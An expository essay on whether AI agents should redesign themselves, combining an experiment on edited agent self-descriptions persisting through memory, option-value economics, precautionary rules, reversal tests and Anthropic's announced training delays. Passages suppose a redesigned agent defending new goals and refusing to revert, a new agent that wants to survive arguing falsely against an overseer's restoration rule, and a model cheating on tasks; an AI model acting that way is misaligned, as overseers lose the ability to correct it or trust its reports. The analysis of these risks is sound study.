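An edit may become harder to reverse once the agent has acted on it. Tallam (2026) tested this in *Layered Mutability* with an agent that reads a description of its own character before each task. The original description told it to be careful and to acknowledge uncertainty. An edited version told it to be brief and decisive. With this version, the agent dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it could store memories of those conversations. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

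A second language model scored the agent's answers to five difficult requests, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice.

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

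The edit had raised the score for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the description, the score was still 3.4 points above where it started, so 68 per cent of the increase remained. Anyone who checked only the description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

The experiment was small and used models from a single family. Tallam also did not give the same conversations to an agent with the original description. That comparison is important because users who reward speed might have made that agent more decisive too. The memories may therefore have preserved the users' preferences rather than the effects of the edit. Deleting the memories as well would have returned the agent to its starting condition, so the result shows that reversing part of a change may not be enough, but not that the change was permanent.

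An agent that deletes everything it has stored since an edit also loses whatever it learned in that time. A more selective repair would have to find each later memory, rule or tool that the edit had influenced. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to do this or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts adapting again.

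### How radical these edits are

In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) ranks changes by how deep they go. A system can change a local rule, the rules that control other rules or the way it revises them, or the standard by which it judges its revisions. Most edits in the 2026 experiments belong near the shallow end. The agents in the Self-Healing Harness changed their instructions while an outside program kept the standard fixed. In EvoUndo, the model changed settings and tools to complete tasks that someone else had chosen. Tallam's experiment came closest to a change of values because it altered how much the agent cared about caution, but Tallam wrote the edit and the agent did not choose it.

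An agent should therefore not treat 41 per cent as the chance that it will be unable to undo a radical redesign, because the figure comes from one model, one set of commands and much shallower changes. Deeper changes are plausibly riskier, since a change to the standard of judgment can affect every later decision, but depth is not the only factor. A program that rewrites its goals inside a sealed simulation may be easier to restore than one that has changed a single setting and then acted on it for a year.

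The experiments bear more directly on the reversible trial in the original three-way choice, in which the agent keeps a copy of its old design. A complete copy would solve the problem of the forgotten 30-second limit, because the agent would not have to guess which parts to record. But restoring the copy would not undo what the redesigned agent had already done, including writing to memory outside the copy or teaching other programs.

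## What it is worth to wait or keep a way back

A reversible trial uses resources and delays some of the benefits of a redesign, and waiting delays all of them. Economists worked out when such drawbacks are worth accepting by studying wild land, which its owner can develop at any time but cannot restore afterwards.

### The cost of deciding too soon

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, noticed a mistake in the usual way of assessing such projects. Analysts tended to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and approve the project if the total was positive. This ignores the fact that the owner may learn more later and could use that knowledge only if the land is still wild. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping the chance to use later knowledge quasi-option value.

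Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, derive it in a model with two periods. The owner can develop the land in the first period, or leave it wild and choose again in the second. Let B be the extra benefit of having the land developed during the first period, and X the uncertain extra benefit of having it developed during the second. Leaving the land wild counts as zero. The owner's choices are then worth:

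- Develop now: B + E[X]
- Wait, but learn nothing: max(0, E[X])
- Wait, and learn X before choosing again: E[max(0, X)]

Here E means the average, weighted by probability. Quasi-option value is the difference between the last two lines:

QOV = E[max(0, X)] − max(0, E[X])

It is never negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 10, and that X is 60 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The average of X is 36 − 20 = 16, so developing now is worth 10 + 16 = 26, while waiting without learning anything is worth only 16. But if the owner will learn X before deciding, they can leave the land undeveloped if X turns out to be −50, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36. The quasi-option value is 36 − 16 = 20, which is the expected loss the owner avoids.

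If B had been 25, the owner should have developed the land at once, even though development is irreversible and more information was coming. Arrow and Fisher accepted this. In a passage quoted in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), they wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against its costs as usual.

Fisher and Hanemann's example is a wild perennial relative of corn found through a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They imagine a planner deciding, just before the discovery, whether to preserve or develop the land. They assume a 25 per cent chance that preserving it will bring any benefit and a 90 per cent chance that developing it will. The expected future benefits are about $0.76 billion for preservation and $3.11 billion for development. Even so, the quasi-option value is $328 million, and the planner should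 develop the land at once only if the immediate gain exceeds that.

If an agent has set up its decision properly, including the later choice and the expected information, it has already counted quasi-option value, and adding it to a cautious option would count it twice. Quasi-option value measures only what learning is worth to someone who waits, so it can be large even when waiting is a mistake. Not every cautious option has this value. As the OECD points out, it requires a chance to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

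### When more learning does not favour waiting

It seems natural that people who expect to learn more should take fewer irreversible steps in the meantime. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision-makers who hold the same beliefs now but expect different amounts of information later. This view holds when the irreversible step is all or nothing. If someone who expects little information should wait, someone who expects more should wait too. More information can make waiting more valuable, but it cannot make the step more valuable, because the step leaves nothing to decide. Epstein got the same result for a planner who can pave any fraction of a stretch of farmland. The more the planner expects to learn, the less the planner should pave now.

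In other models, including one about saving, the effect can go either way. Spending is irreversible in the sense that nobody can save money they have already spent. Suppose someone splits their wealth between spending now and investing for later. Of the two businesses they can invest in, one will quadruple the money and the other will lose it all, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Someone who will not find out which is which should put half in each and double their money for certain. Someone who will find out can quadruple it. The table shows the best share to spend now for two people, one more averse to risk than the other.

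| Utility of spending c | Share spent now if they will not learn | Share spent now if they will learn |
|---|---|---|
| −1/c (more risk-averse) | 59% | 67% |
| √c (less risk-averse) | 33% | 20% |

Learning makes each unit saved more productive, which is a reason to save more, but it also means that less saving is enough for a comfortable future. The second effect is stronger for the more risk-averse person, so the prospect of learning leads that person to take more of the irreversible step.

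Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar conflict for a substance that may turn out to be toxic, where the damage depends on how much people have consumed in total. If scientists will soon know how harmful it is, people can go on consuming it and cut back later if necessary. But people who expect to adjust their consumption to the news will also, on average, carry more risk later, which is a reason to cut back now. The second effect wins only if

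−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

where v is the utility function and the dashes mark its first, second and third derivatives. The left side is called prudence and measures how strongly an uncertain future makes someone save. The expression in brackets on the right is the usual measure of risk aversion. For √c, prudence is 1.5/c and twice the risk aversion is 1/c, so the condition holds. For −1/c the figures are 3/c and 4/c, and it fails.

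Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, think that because of such effects, the economic basis for a general prescription of early precaution is weak. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable, reporting that the expected result holds more widely than economists had recognized, but not for people who are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

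Permanently adopting a single redesign is an all-or-nothing choice, so Epstein's simplest result applies, and the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting. Many small edits whose effects accumulate are more like the toxic substance. If an agent will soon learn how harmful its edits are, it might reasonably make more of them now, provided it can compensate by editing itself less later.

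### Inferring doubt from a taste for larger menus

An agent needs a list of the values X might take to calculate quasi-option value. An agent that suspects it has overlooked something lacks a complete list but may still want to keep its options open. In 1979 David Kreps showed how much an observer can infer from that wish alone.

Kreps considered choices between menus, where the person picks an item from the menu later. Someone who knows what they will want should value a menu only for its best item. If a diner would rather book a restaurant that serves fish and steak than one that serves only fish or one that serves only steak, the diner is presumably unsure which they will feel like eating. Kreps assumed that an extra item never makes a menu worse, and that if some items add nothing to a menu, they also add nothing once the menu has grown. He proved that someone who meets these conditions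 ranks menus as if by

V(A) = Σₛ max uₛ(a)

where the maximum is over the items a on menu A. Each s is a possible later state of mind with its own utility function. The theorem does not start from a list of these states. The observer works them out from the person's choices.

Suppose an agent acts as if there were a 0.6 chance that it will value a new design at 10 and a 0.4 chance that it will value it at −5, while it will value its old design at 4 in either case. A menu with only the new design is worth 6 − 2 = 4, and a menu with only the old design is also worth 4. A menu with both is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 3.6 in value to keep both available.

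In Kreps's theorem, many different lists of states can explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini removed most of this ambiguity in 2001 by letting menus include lotteries. The person acts as if they might later have certain preferences, and their choices now determine exactly which ones. The choices still do not determine the probabilities, because making a state twice as likely but half as important leads to the same choices.

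Economists interested in unforeseen contingencies were drawn to these theorems because an agent can rank menus without describing anything that might happen. But the ranking does not show that the agent is unaware of anything. A diner who knows every relevant fact about fish, steak and their own moods, except which mood they will be in, would choose the same menus. Piermont's test, described earlier, separates the two cases better because it also offers conditional plans. The fully aware diner would be content to commit to "fish if the evening is hot, steak if it is cold", while someone who expects to think of something new would still give something up to postpone the choice.

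An agent can be indifferent to larger menus without being fully aware. If it has never suspected that it has overlooked something, it sees no reason to keep options open, though it may need them badly. *Irreversibility, ignorance, and the intergenerational equity-efficiency trade-off* (Hoberg and Baumgärtner, 2013) models a generation that uses up a resource such as oil without any idea that this will harm the next. A planner limits the use of the resource and sets aside some capital for the next generation, aiming to leave both equally well off without waste. The damage becomes known only after the resource has gone into production, when no remaining plan is both equal and efficient. The planner can restore equality by handing over more capital, but everyone could have been better off if the planner had known from the start. Or the planner can choose an efficient plan that leaves the later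 generation worse off.

A redesigned agent could be in the same position. The remedies it kept might let it compensate for an unexpected harm but not recover what it could have had.

Waiting can also add options. Steele and Stefánsson note that the people who chose hydropower for Iceland in 1904 were unaware of some alternatives, such as large-scale wind and solar power. Similarly, an agent that puts off a redesign may think of a better one. Comparing only the sets of options it can already list leaves out the value of that possibility, and so can understate the value of waiting.

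### Waiting when the choice is about oneself

Suppose a redesign has a 0.8 probability of going well, which would be worth 10 to an agent, and a 0.2 probability of going badly, which would be worth −30. Keeping the present design is worth 0, and adopting the redesign now has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2. If the agent could wait without losing anything and find out how the redesign would go, it would adopt only in the good case, so waiting would have an expected value of 8. The difference of 6 is the quasi-option value. Several features of self-modification can reduce it.

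The agent may be able to learn what matters only by making the change. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of drilling for oil off the coast of California, where only a well will show whether there is enough oil to sell. They think that for most environmental decisions the important doubts are about what development would destroy, and that research can settle those without development. For a radical redesign, the important doubts may be ones the agent can settle only by making the change, especially if Paul is right that some things can be learned only by experience. In that case the agent learns nothing by waiting, and the quasi-option value of waiting is zero.

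This strengthens the case for a trial, which is the agent's equivalent of an exploratory well. The trial's value depends on how much of the change it must include to reveal anything. Suppose the agent loses nothing by running a trial, and the trial never raises a false alarm but detects only half of the bad cases. Adopting the redesign unless the trial shows a problem is then worth 8 − 0.1 × 30 = 5, so the trial provides half of the possible gain of 6. A trial of one component would provide none of that gain if the harm came from how the components worked together.

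An agent might instead wait for others to try the redesign first. It could then learn from their results without changing itself, but if every agent waits, there will be no results to learn from.

Waiting can also be worse than acting now, because later gains are discounted. In an example from *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), a project costs 1 and is equally likely to pay 4 or nothing, so investing now has an expected value of 1. Someone who waits will know the result and invest only in the good case, for a gain of 3. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5β, where β is the discount factor, and is better than investing now only if β is above two thirds.

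The same arithmetic applies if β is the probability that the opportunity will still be available. For the redesign, waiting is worth 8β and adopting now is worth 2, so the agent should wait if it has more than a one in four chance of getting the offer again. It can tolerate a greater risk of losing the opportunity than Traeger's investor because the bad outcome is much worse. But if Dracula makes his offer only once, β is zero, and the person gains nothing by learning more the next day.

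The calculations so far assume that the agent's values stay the same while it waits. But they can drift even if it adopts no redesign. Suppose that with probability d it comes to favour the redesign whatever the evidence shows. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − d) + 2d = 8 − 6d, which is never less than the 2 it would get by adopting now.

Drift can do more damage than this. If the drifted agent would want exactly the result the present agent fears, it would adopt the redesign only in the bad case. The value of waiting would then be 8(1 − d) − 6d = 8 − 14d, which is below 2 when d is above 3/7. When d is above 4/7, the value is negative, and the agent would do better to make the redesign impossible. Such an agent prefers a smaller menu, like the father who had a vasectomy. Kreps's conditions rule out this preference, but the more general theorem of Dekel and colleagues allows it.

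A way back has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent adopts the redesign but keeps a copy of its old design, and a bad redesign costs it only 5 if it goes back promptly. Let r be the probability that it will go back if the redesign turns out badly. Then adopting is worth

8 − 0.2 × [5r + 30(1 − r)] = 2 + 5r

The way back is therefore worth 5r, before counting the cost of keeping the copy. It is worth 5 if the agent is sure to use it and nothing if the agent never will.

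The agent could easily overestimate r if it is confident that it would go back from most changes, because r depends only on whether it would go back from the bad ones. If four fifths of the bad cases involve new goals that the agent would defend, and it would go back in all the others, r is 0.2 and the way back is worth only 1. Technical failures reduce r further, since software agents often cannot fully undo their edits. The agent can raise r by giving the copy to someone else with the power to restore it, but it then has to consider whether that person's judgment will be sound.

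### Committing before knowing what one will discover

An agent that expects to drift, or to refuse to go back, can commit itself in advance. But an early commitment is based only on what the agent was aware of at the time. *Open-minded updatelessness* addresses how an agent can keep its commitments and still respond to considerations it had not conceived of when it made them. The essay extends the updateless decision theory described earlier to agents whose awareness grows.

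The essay's example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Alice's opponent is a predictor who moves first and knows in advance how she will respond to each move. The predictor will swerve if she is going to keep going whatever happens, but will keep going if she would swerve when challenged. So Alice benefits from committing to keep going.

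Alice has not thought of a "crazy" predictor, who keeps going no matter what. The table gives her payoffs, with figures invented for illustration.

| Alice's response if the predictor keeps going | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 1 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

Alice thinks of the second column only after she sees the predictor keep going. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her plan and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the outset, had she thought of it, and follows the plan that would have been best at that point given that probability. If the probability is p, keeping going has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p, and swerving has a payoff of −1. She should therefore swerve if p is above 2/11, or about 0.18.

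Others can exploit this open-mindedness. Suppose p is high enough for Alice to swerve. A normal predictor can foresee this and keep going to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas the predictor would otherwise have swerved and she would have got 1. According to the essay, no rule can always choose the plan that was best at the start and also always prevent such exploitation. It recommends choosing the best plan and accepting that others will sometimes exploit it. This is reasonable if crazy predictors are fairly common, because an occasional loss of 2 matters less than a crash. An agent that mostly meets opponents who try to manipulate it has more reason to stay closed-minded.

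The same conflict arises when an agent commits itself before a redesign. Suppose it tells an overseer to restore its old design if its performance on a certain test falls by a tenth. If the commitment is closed, the overseer has to restore the old design even if the new agent has discovered that the test measures the wrong thing. If the commitment is open, the new agent can argue that the old agent would have written a different rule had it known about the discovery. But a new agent that wants to survive has a reason to argue this even if it is false. A sensible compromise would allow the exception only if the overseer, or a copy of the old agent, can verify the discovery and accepts it by the old standards.

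The essay also describes cases where an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded. The agent may expect that staying open will lead it to beliefs or preferences it does not endorse now, which is the problem of drift again. Or others may respond better to a fixed policy, perhaps because it is easier to predict. The essay leaves open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values as well as its beliefs. It also leaves the agent to set p, so the value of a commitment to reconsider depends on how well the agent judges the new possibility.

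Competition makes the problem worse. In a game of chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, so each has a reason to commit before the other does, and therefore before thinking of everything that matters. According to the essay, early, powerful AI systems might make disastrous commitments in this way.

### A company that pays to delay its successor

AI companies face a similar choice when they build a new model, particularly if earlier models help to build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, announced two delays. The company put off pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

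Amodei says that the six weeks are mainly for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. This condition gives the delay some option value that a fixed delay followed by the same training run would lack, because what the company learns can change what it does.

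Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining a substantial setback, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How far it sets Anthropic back depends on what the company would have done otherwise. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a 2026 post by StanislavKrym, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

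The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled how long the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. So the delay may give Anthropic six weeks to prepare for one model, but it gives everyone else only a few more days to prepare for dangerous AI. The estimate does not measure how much Anthropic will learn in those six weeks or how much safer that will make the model.

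The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up. The group estimates that applying it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

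Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. Even with six more generations of models before people lost control, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop unconditionally instead of making longer waits depend on its competitors. Lifland also wants a much longer slowdown, but doubts that the United States can reasonably slow down that much without an agreement with China. In terms of Traeger's example, competition lowers β for a company that waits alone, because its rivals may take the opportunity. An agreement binding all the companies would raise β.

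The length of the wait also limits what Anthropic can learn from it. While the new model is barred from improving its successors, staff can learn about it through other tests, without taking the risky step. Two weeks might be enough to find a model that cheats on its tasks, but probably not to find a fault that appears only after months of use. The model would then start work on its successor with the fault still in it.

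## Rules that favour leaving things as they are

An agent that has waited as long as is useful may still be unable to list what a redesign would do. It may then use a conservative heuristic, a simple rule that favours the existing state or familiar actions when consequences are poorly understood. These rules need less information than an expected utility calculation, but they all need some, and an agent facing a radical redesign may not have even that much.

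### Judging each option by its worst outcome

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires an agent to rank the outcomes but not to assign them probabilities.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known counterexample to maximin in 1975. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an interesting, well-paid one. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a plane crash. Maximin therefore favours the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is.

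The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suitable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that precaution about the environment is reasonable under the same conditions. A radical redesign may well meet the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. It is less likely to meet the condition about gains, since an agent that cared little about improving on its present design would have no reason to consider changing it.

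Another problem is that unawareness can make maximin favour a new design only because the agent knows less about it. The longer an agent has used a design, the more ways it knows that the design can fail. Suppose it has learned that its present design can lead to a loss of 20, while the worst it can imagine from the new one is a loss of 10. Maximin then favours the new design. The agent could add a catch-all to both options for outcomes it hasn't thought of, but if it sets no limit on how bad those could be, neither option has a worst outcome to compare.

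### Precaution and the record of surprises

The precautionary principle has many versions. Participants in the 1998 Wingspread Conference said that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. The principle can be applied to a credible threat without assigning it a probability.

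One defence of the precautionary principle is that waiting lets an agent learn before acting. *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) gives another, which applies even when the agent has no time to wait. An ordinary risk analysis counts only the risks that somebody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, it makes poorly understood options look better than they are, and a rule of precaution can correct the error.

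An agent can suspect this error because, as Grant and Quiggin argue, having discovered possibilities it had overlooked gives it grounds to expect more. Those grounds are weaker than they look. An agent can never confirm that its list of possibilities was complete, so its experience could not have supported the opposite conclusion. The agent also needs a record of how the surprises turned out.

Their main example has this structure, with figures invented for illustration. A redesign would bring a benefit of 10 but has a one in five chance of causing damage. The agent expects any damage to mean a loss of 20. But one redesign in four is of a type where damage means a loss of 200, a possibility the agent has not thought of. A study would reveal the type but reduce the payoff by 1.

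| Plan | Value as the agent sees it | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt without a study | 6 | −3 |
| Study, then adopt unless the study reveals the dangerous type | 5 | 3.5 |
| Keep the present design without a study | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes expected utility over only the outcomes it has thought of adopts the redesign without doing the study, because the study seems unable to change its decision.

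Grant and Quiggin's strong form of the principle applies when the agent has a secure option, one not open to surprises. It excludes every plan that might bring a surprise worse than the secure option. This rules out both adopting the redesign blindly and doing the study, because an agent that discovered the danger would have lost 1 for nothing. Grant and Quiggin consider this too conservative. Their modified form allows a risky plan if the agent can fall back on something safe when a surprise appears, and if the known loss from doing so is smaller than the expected gain if no surprise appears. Here the loss is 1 and the gain is 5, so the agent may do the study.

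Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified form does better than the strong form whenever a bad surprise is less likely than not. In this example, the study is worth doing as long as the probability of the dangerous type is below five in six. The strong form does better than ignoring the problem exactly when adopting the redesign would have a negative expected value, which the agent cannot check beforehand. They suggest thinking of the rule as advice from someone better informed, which the agent can trust to the extent that similar advice has worked before.

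The modified form helps only if the agent discovers the danger while it is still able and willing to fall back. Studying the redesign's code may reveal technical faults in time, but not a harm that appears only after the agent has changed its goals.

The burden of proof also affects whether a project's proponent looks for danger. Grant and Quiggin describe a proponent who keeps the benefit of a project while society bears any damage. If the regulator approves projects by default, the proponent has nothing to gain from a study, which costs money and might lead to the project's rejection. If the regulator rejects unstudied projects, the proponent has a reason to pay for a study. An agent that would gain from its own redesign while others bore the risk is in the same position, so its overseer should ask for evidence of safety instead of waiting for evidence of harm.

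The case for precaution depends on past surprises having been bad, but Steele and Stefánsson reply that the record varies by type of decision. Even new technology has brought good surprises as well as bad ones. They point out that when scientists first sent information between house-sized computers in the late 1960s, most people could not foresee that everyone would later carry a pocket-sized computer with access to most of human knowledge.

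An agent might similarly find that the surprises from enlarging its memory were mostly good and those from editing its goals mostly bad. It would then have a reason for precaution only about editing its goals. But judging each kind of change separately leaves fewer cases to learn from, especially if the agent has rarely edited its goals.

### When precaution forbids every option

In a 2003 article that Grant and Quiggin quote, Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because no course of action is free of risk. People who think the principle guides them must be ignoring some risks. For a redesign, the ignored risks would probably be those of staying the same. A present design may have a fault nobody has noticed, or may stop working when its surroundings change.

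Grant and Quiggin avoid the contradiction by requiring a secure option, which may carry familiar risks but no surprises. Their answer is sound but restricts the principle to agents that have such an option. A program that has done the same job for years in the same conditions may have one, but a program that defends a network against attackers who keep inventing new methods probably does not, because its present design could also fail in ways it has not conceived.

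An agent without a secure option could choose whichever option is less open to bad surprises. But it would then have to estimate how likely and how bad each option's surprises would be, which is what it hoped to avoid by using a simple rule.

### Asking why the change has not already happened

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a heuristic for human enhancement, by which they mean improving a capacity beyond its normal healthy state or adding a new one. They think people should ask, before making such a change, why humans have not already evolved that way. Evolution has produced brains far more complex than anything engineers have designed, so if an apparently easy improvement has not evolved, it may have a hidden drawback.

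They accept three kinds of answer:

- Conditions may have changed. A brain that used more energy would have been a burden when food was scarce but may be affordable now.
- Evolution may have lacked the means or the time to produce the trait.
- People may want something that evolution did not select for, such as contraception.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updates the heuristic and considers a pill that seems to improve long-term memory. If neither changed conditions nor the limits of evolution explain why humans lack better memories, the pill probably has some effect that would reduce the number of descendants a person leaves. If nobody has a plausible idea of what the effect is, people should be wary, because it could be a delayed illness or a subtle loss of function. Laboratory mice engineered to have better memories, for example, also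 became more sensitive to pain. If people can identify the effect and think it worth accepting, this reason for suspicion disappears, though the pill may still have unrelated side effects.

The strength of the advice depends on what people know. If they have a plausible evolutionary explanation that suggests harm, they have a strong reason not to use the pill. If they have no explanation, the heuristic supports only great caution, and good trial evidence can outweigh it.

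Unlike maximin, this heuristic can provide evidence of a harm that nobody has conceived. If an apparently useful trait is absent, that suggests something is wrong with the trait. But this evidence does not show how bad the harm is, or whether it would matter to someone who does not care about leaving descendants.

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object that such reasoning treats evolution as better at design than it is. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overestimating evolution would only produce false alarms. An enhancement that passes an overly strict test deserves more confidence.

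The heuristic could be extended to an artificial agent that acquired its design through training. The agent could ask why training had not already produced the proposed change. Its conditions may have changed since training, training may have been unable to reach the new design, or training may have rewarded something other than what the agent wants. If a programmer chose a feature arbitrarily, however, its survival is poor evidence that it is useful. The heuristic is also harder to apply to a change of goals, because the change would replace the standard by which the agent judges whether a hidden drawback is acceptable.

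### Radical enhancement and fear of the new

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement, even if it has no hidden side effects. He accepts moderate improvements but opposes raising human abilities far above what is currently possible. In his view, many experiences and achievements have a value for humans that they might not have for a very different kind of being. Running a marathon, for instance, matters to people partly because it is hard for a human body. Radically enhanced people might run much faster but lose what made running worthwhile to them. They might also be perfectly content, but Agar does not think their contentment should reassure anyone, because the change would have replaced the standards they once held.

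To apply the argument, a person needs to know what they value now and roughly how far the change would take them from it, but they do not need to predict every consequence. The argument does not fix where moderate change ends, so a long series of moderate steps could lead to a radical result. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) makes a comparison with children, who change profoundly as their minds develop, though no one thinks growing up is bad for them. A defender of Agar could answer that growing up is part of the human life whose value he wants to protect. The argument also gives little guidance to an agent that values only results in the world and has no attachment to its present way of living.

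In an earlier book, *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar discusses uploading, in which a person's brain would be scanned and destroyed and a copy run as a computer program. The philosopher John Searle has argued that running a program is not enough to produce a conscious mind. If he is right, uploading would kill the person. Agar thinks that anyone who takes this possibility seriously should refuse to upload, because by the time uploading is possible, medicine would already offer a long and healthy life.

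Unlike the other arguments for caution, this one concerns an ordinary gamble whose possible outcomes can be named. Suppose that staying biological is worth 80, a conscious upload is worth 100 and death is worth 0. A person should then refuse if the probability that uploading fails is above 0.2. But someone who thinks a conscious upload would be worth 10,000 should refuse only if the probability is above 0.992. So the argument is weaker the more a person expects to gain from a conscious upload. An upload's testimony would not settle whether it was conscious, since an unconscious copy would presumably also report that all was well.

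John Collins defends a less specific caution, rational neophobia (a dislike of the new), which he thinks decision theory should leave room for. He suggests that a theory like Isaac Levi's could do so. In Levi's theory, an agent may have several utility functions with no basis for choosing among them. The agent first eliminates options that are not best under any of these functions, and may then choose among the rest by comparing their worst cases.

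Suppose the present design is worth 4 by every utility function, while the new one is worth anything from −5 to 10. Each is best by some of the functions, so Levi's rule eliminates neither at first. The worst cases are 4 and −5, so a cautious agent keeps its present design, even though it has not estimated that the new one is worse on average. If the present design were worth −6, the new one would be best by every function and the agent would have to adopt it. Levi's rule is therefore less rigid than an absolute ban on the unfamiliar. But the agent has to specify the lowest value the new design could have, which is difficult if it cannot conceive of what might happen.

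### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for what people already have, and they describe several experiments that suggest it is common. In one, researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered to swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although the researchers had assigned the items at random.

In another study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred their existing combination and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable one that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3 per cent preferred their existing combination and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

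Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to expose status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were medically safe. The test is to ask whether lowering intelligence would be good. Most people think it would be bad. Anyone who opposes both changes is committed to the view that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. A quantity that can take many values will have only a few local optima, so it would be surprising if the present level happened to be one. People who hold this view therefore need to explain why the present level is optimal.

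There may be a good reason to leave things as they are. Evolution, for example, has probably kept the human heart close to the best size for the body. Transition costs can also justify not changing. The metric system may be better than the one the United States uses, but switching could cost more than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord think the transition costs of raising intelligence would be modest. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula, for instance, but they do that anyway, and the benefits would be permanent.

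Someone might also argue that the risks of change are a reason to leave things as they are. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible harms outweigh the possible gains in expectation. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen gains such as medicine, literature or music.

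This example shows that surprises can be good. But the people who now judge the change a success were shaped by it, and the tribe might have cared mainly about its own way of life, which has disappeared. One spectacular success also doesn't show how common good surprises are.

Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test needs modifying, that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof, and that it is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. One limit especially relevant to radical redesign, which Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote, is that the test's verdict is less definite for larger changes, because a large interval is more likely than a small one to contain a local optimum.

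A simple example shows why. Let an agent's performance be −(x − 1)², where x is a design setting. The best setting is 1 and the present one is 0, which gives a performance of −1. Raising the setting to 0.5 improves performance to −0.25, while raising it to 3 gives −4 and lowering it to −3 gives −16. Someone who opposed both large changes would be right, even though the present setting is not optimal, but would be wrong to oppose the small increase as well.

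The test also needs a quantity that can go up or down. An agent can ask whether it would be better with less memory, but a new set of goals has no obvious opposite.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to deal with transition costs and risk. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect. Surely people should use it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd for them to damage their brains to prevent this.

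Bostrom and Ord argue that if both judgments are right, there is a strong case for using the therapy even if there had never been any poison, because either way the population ends up with the therapy and no poison. People who decide not to reverse the therapy have already taken its costs and risks into account.

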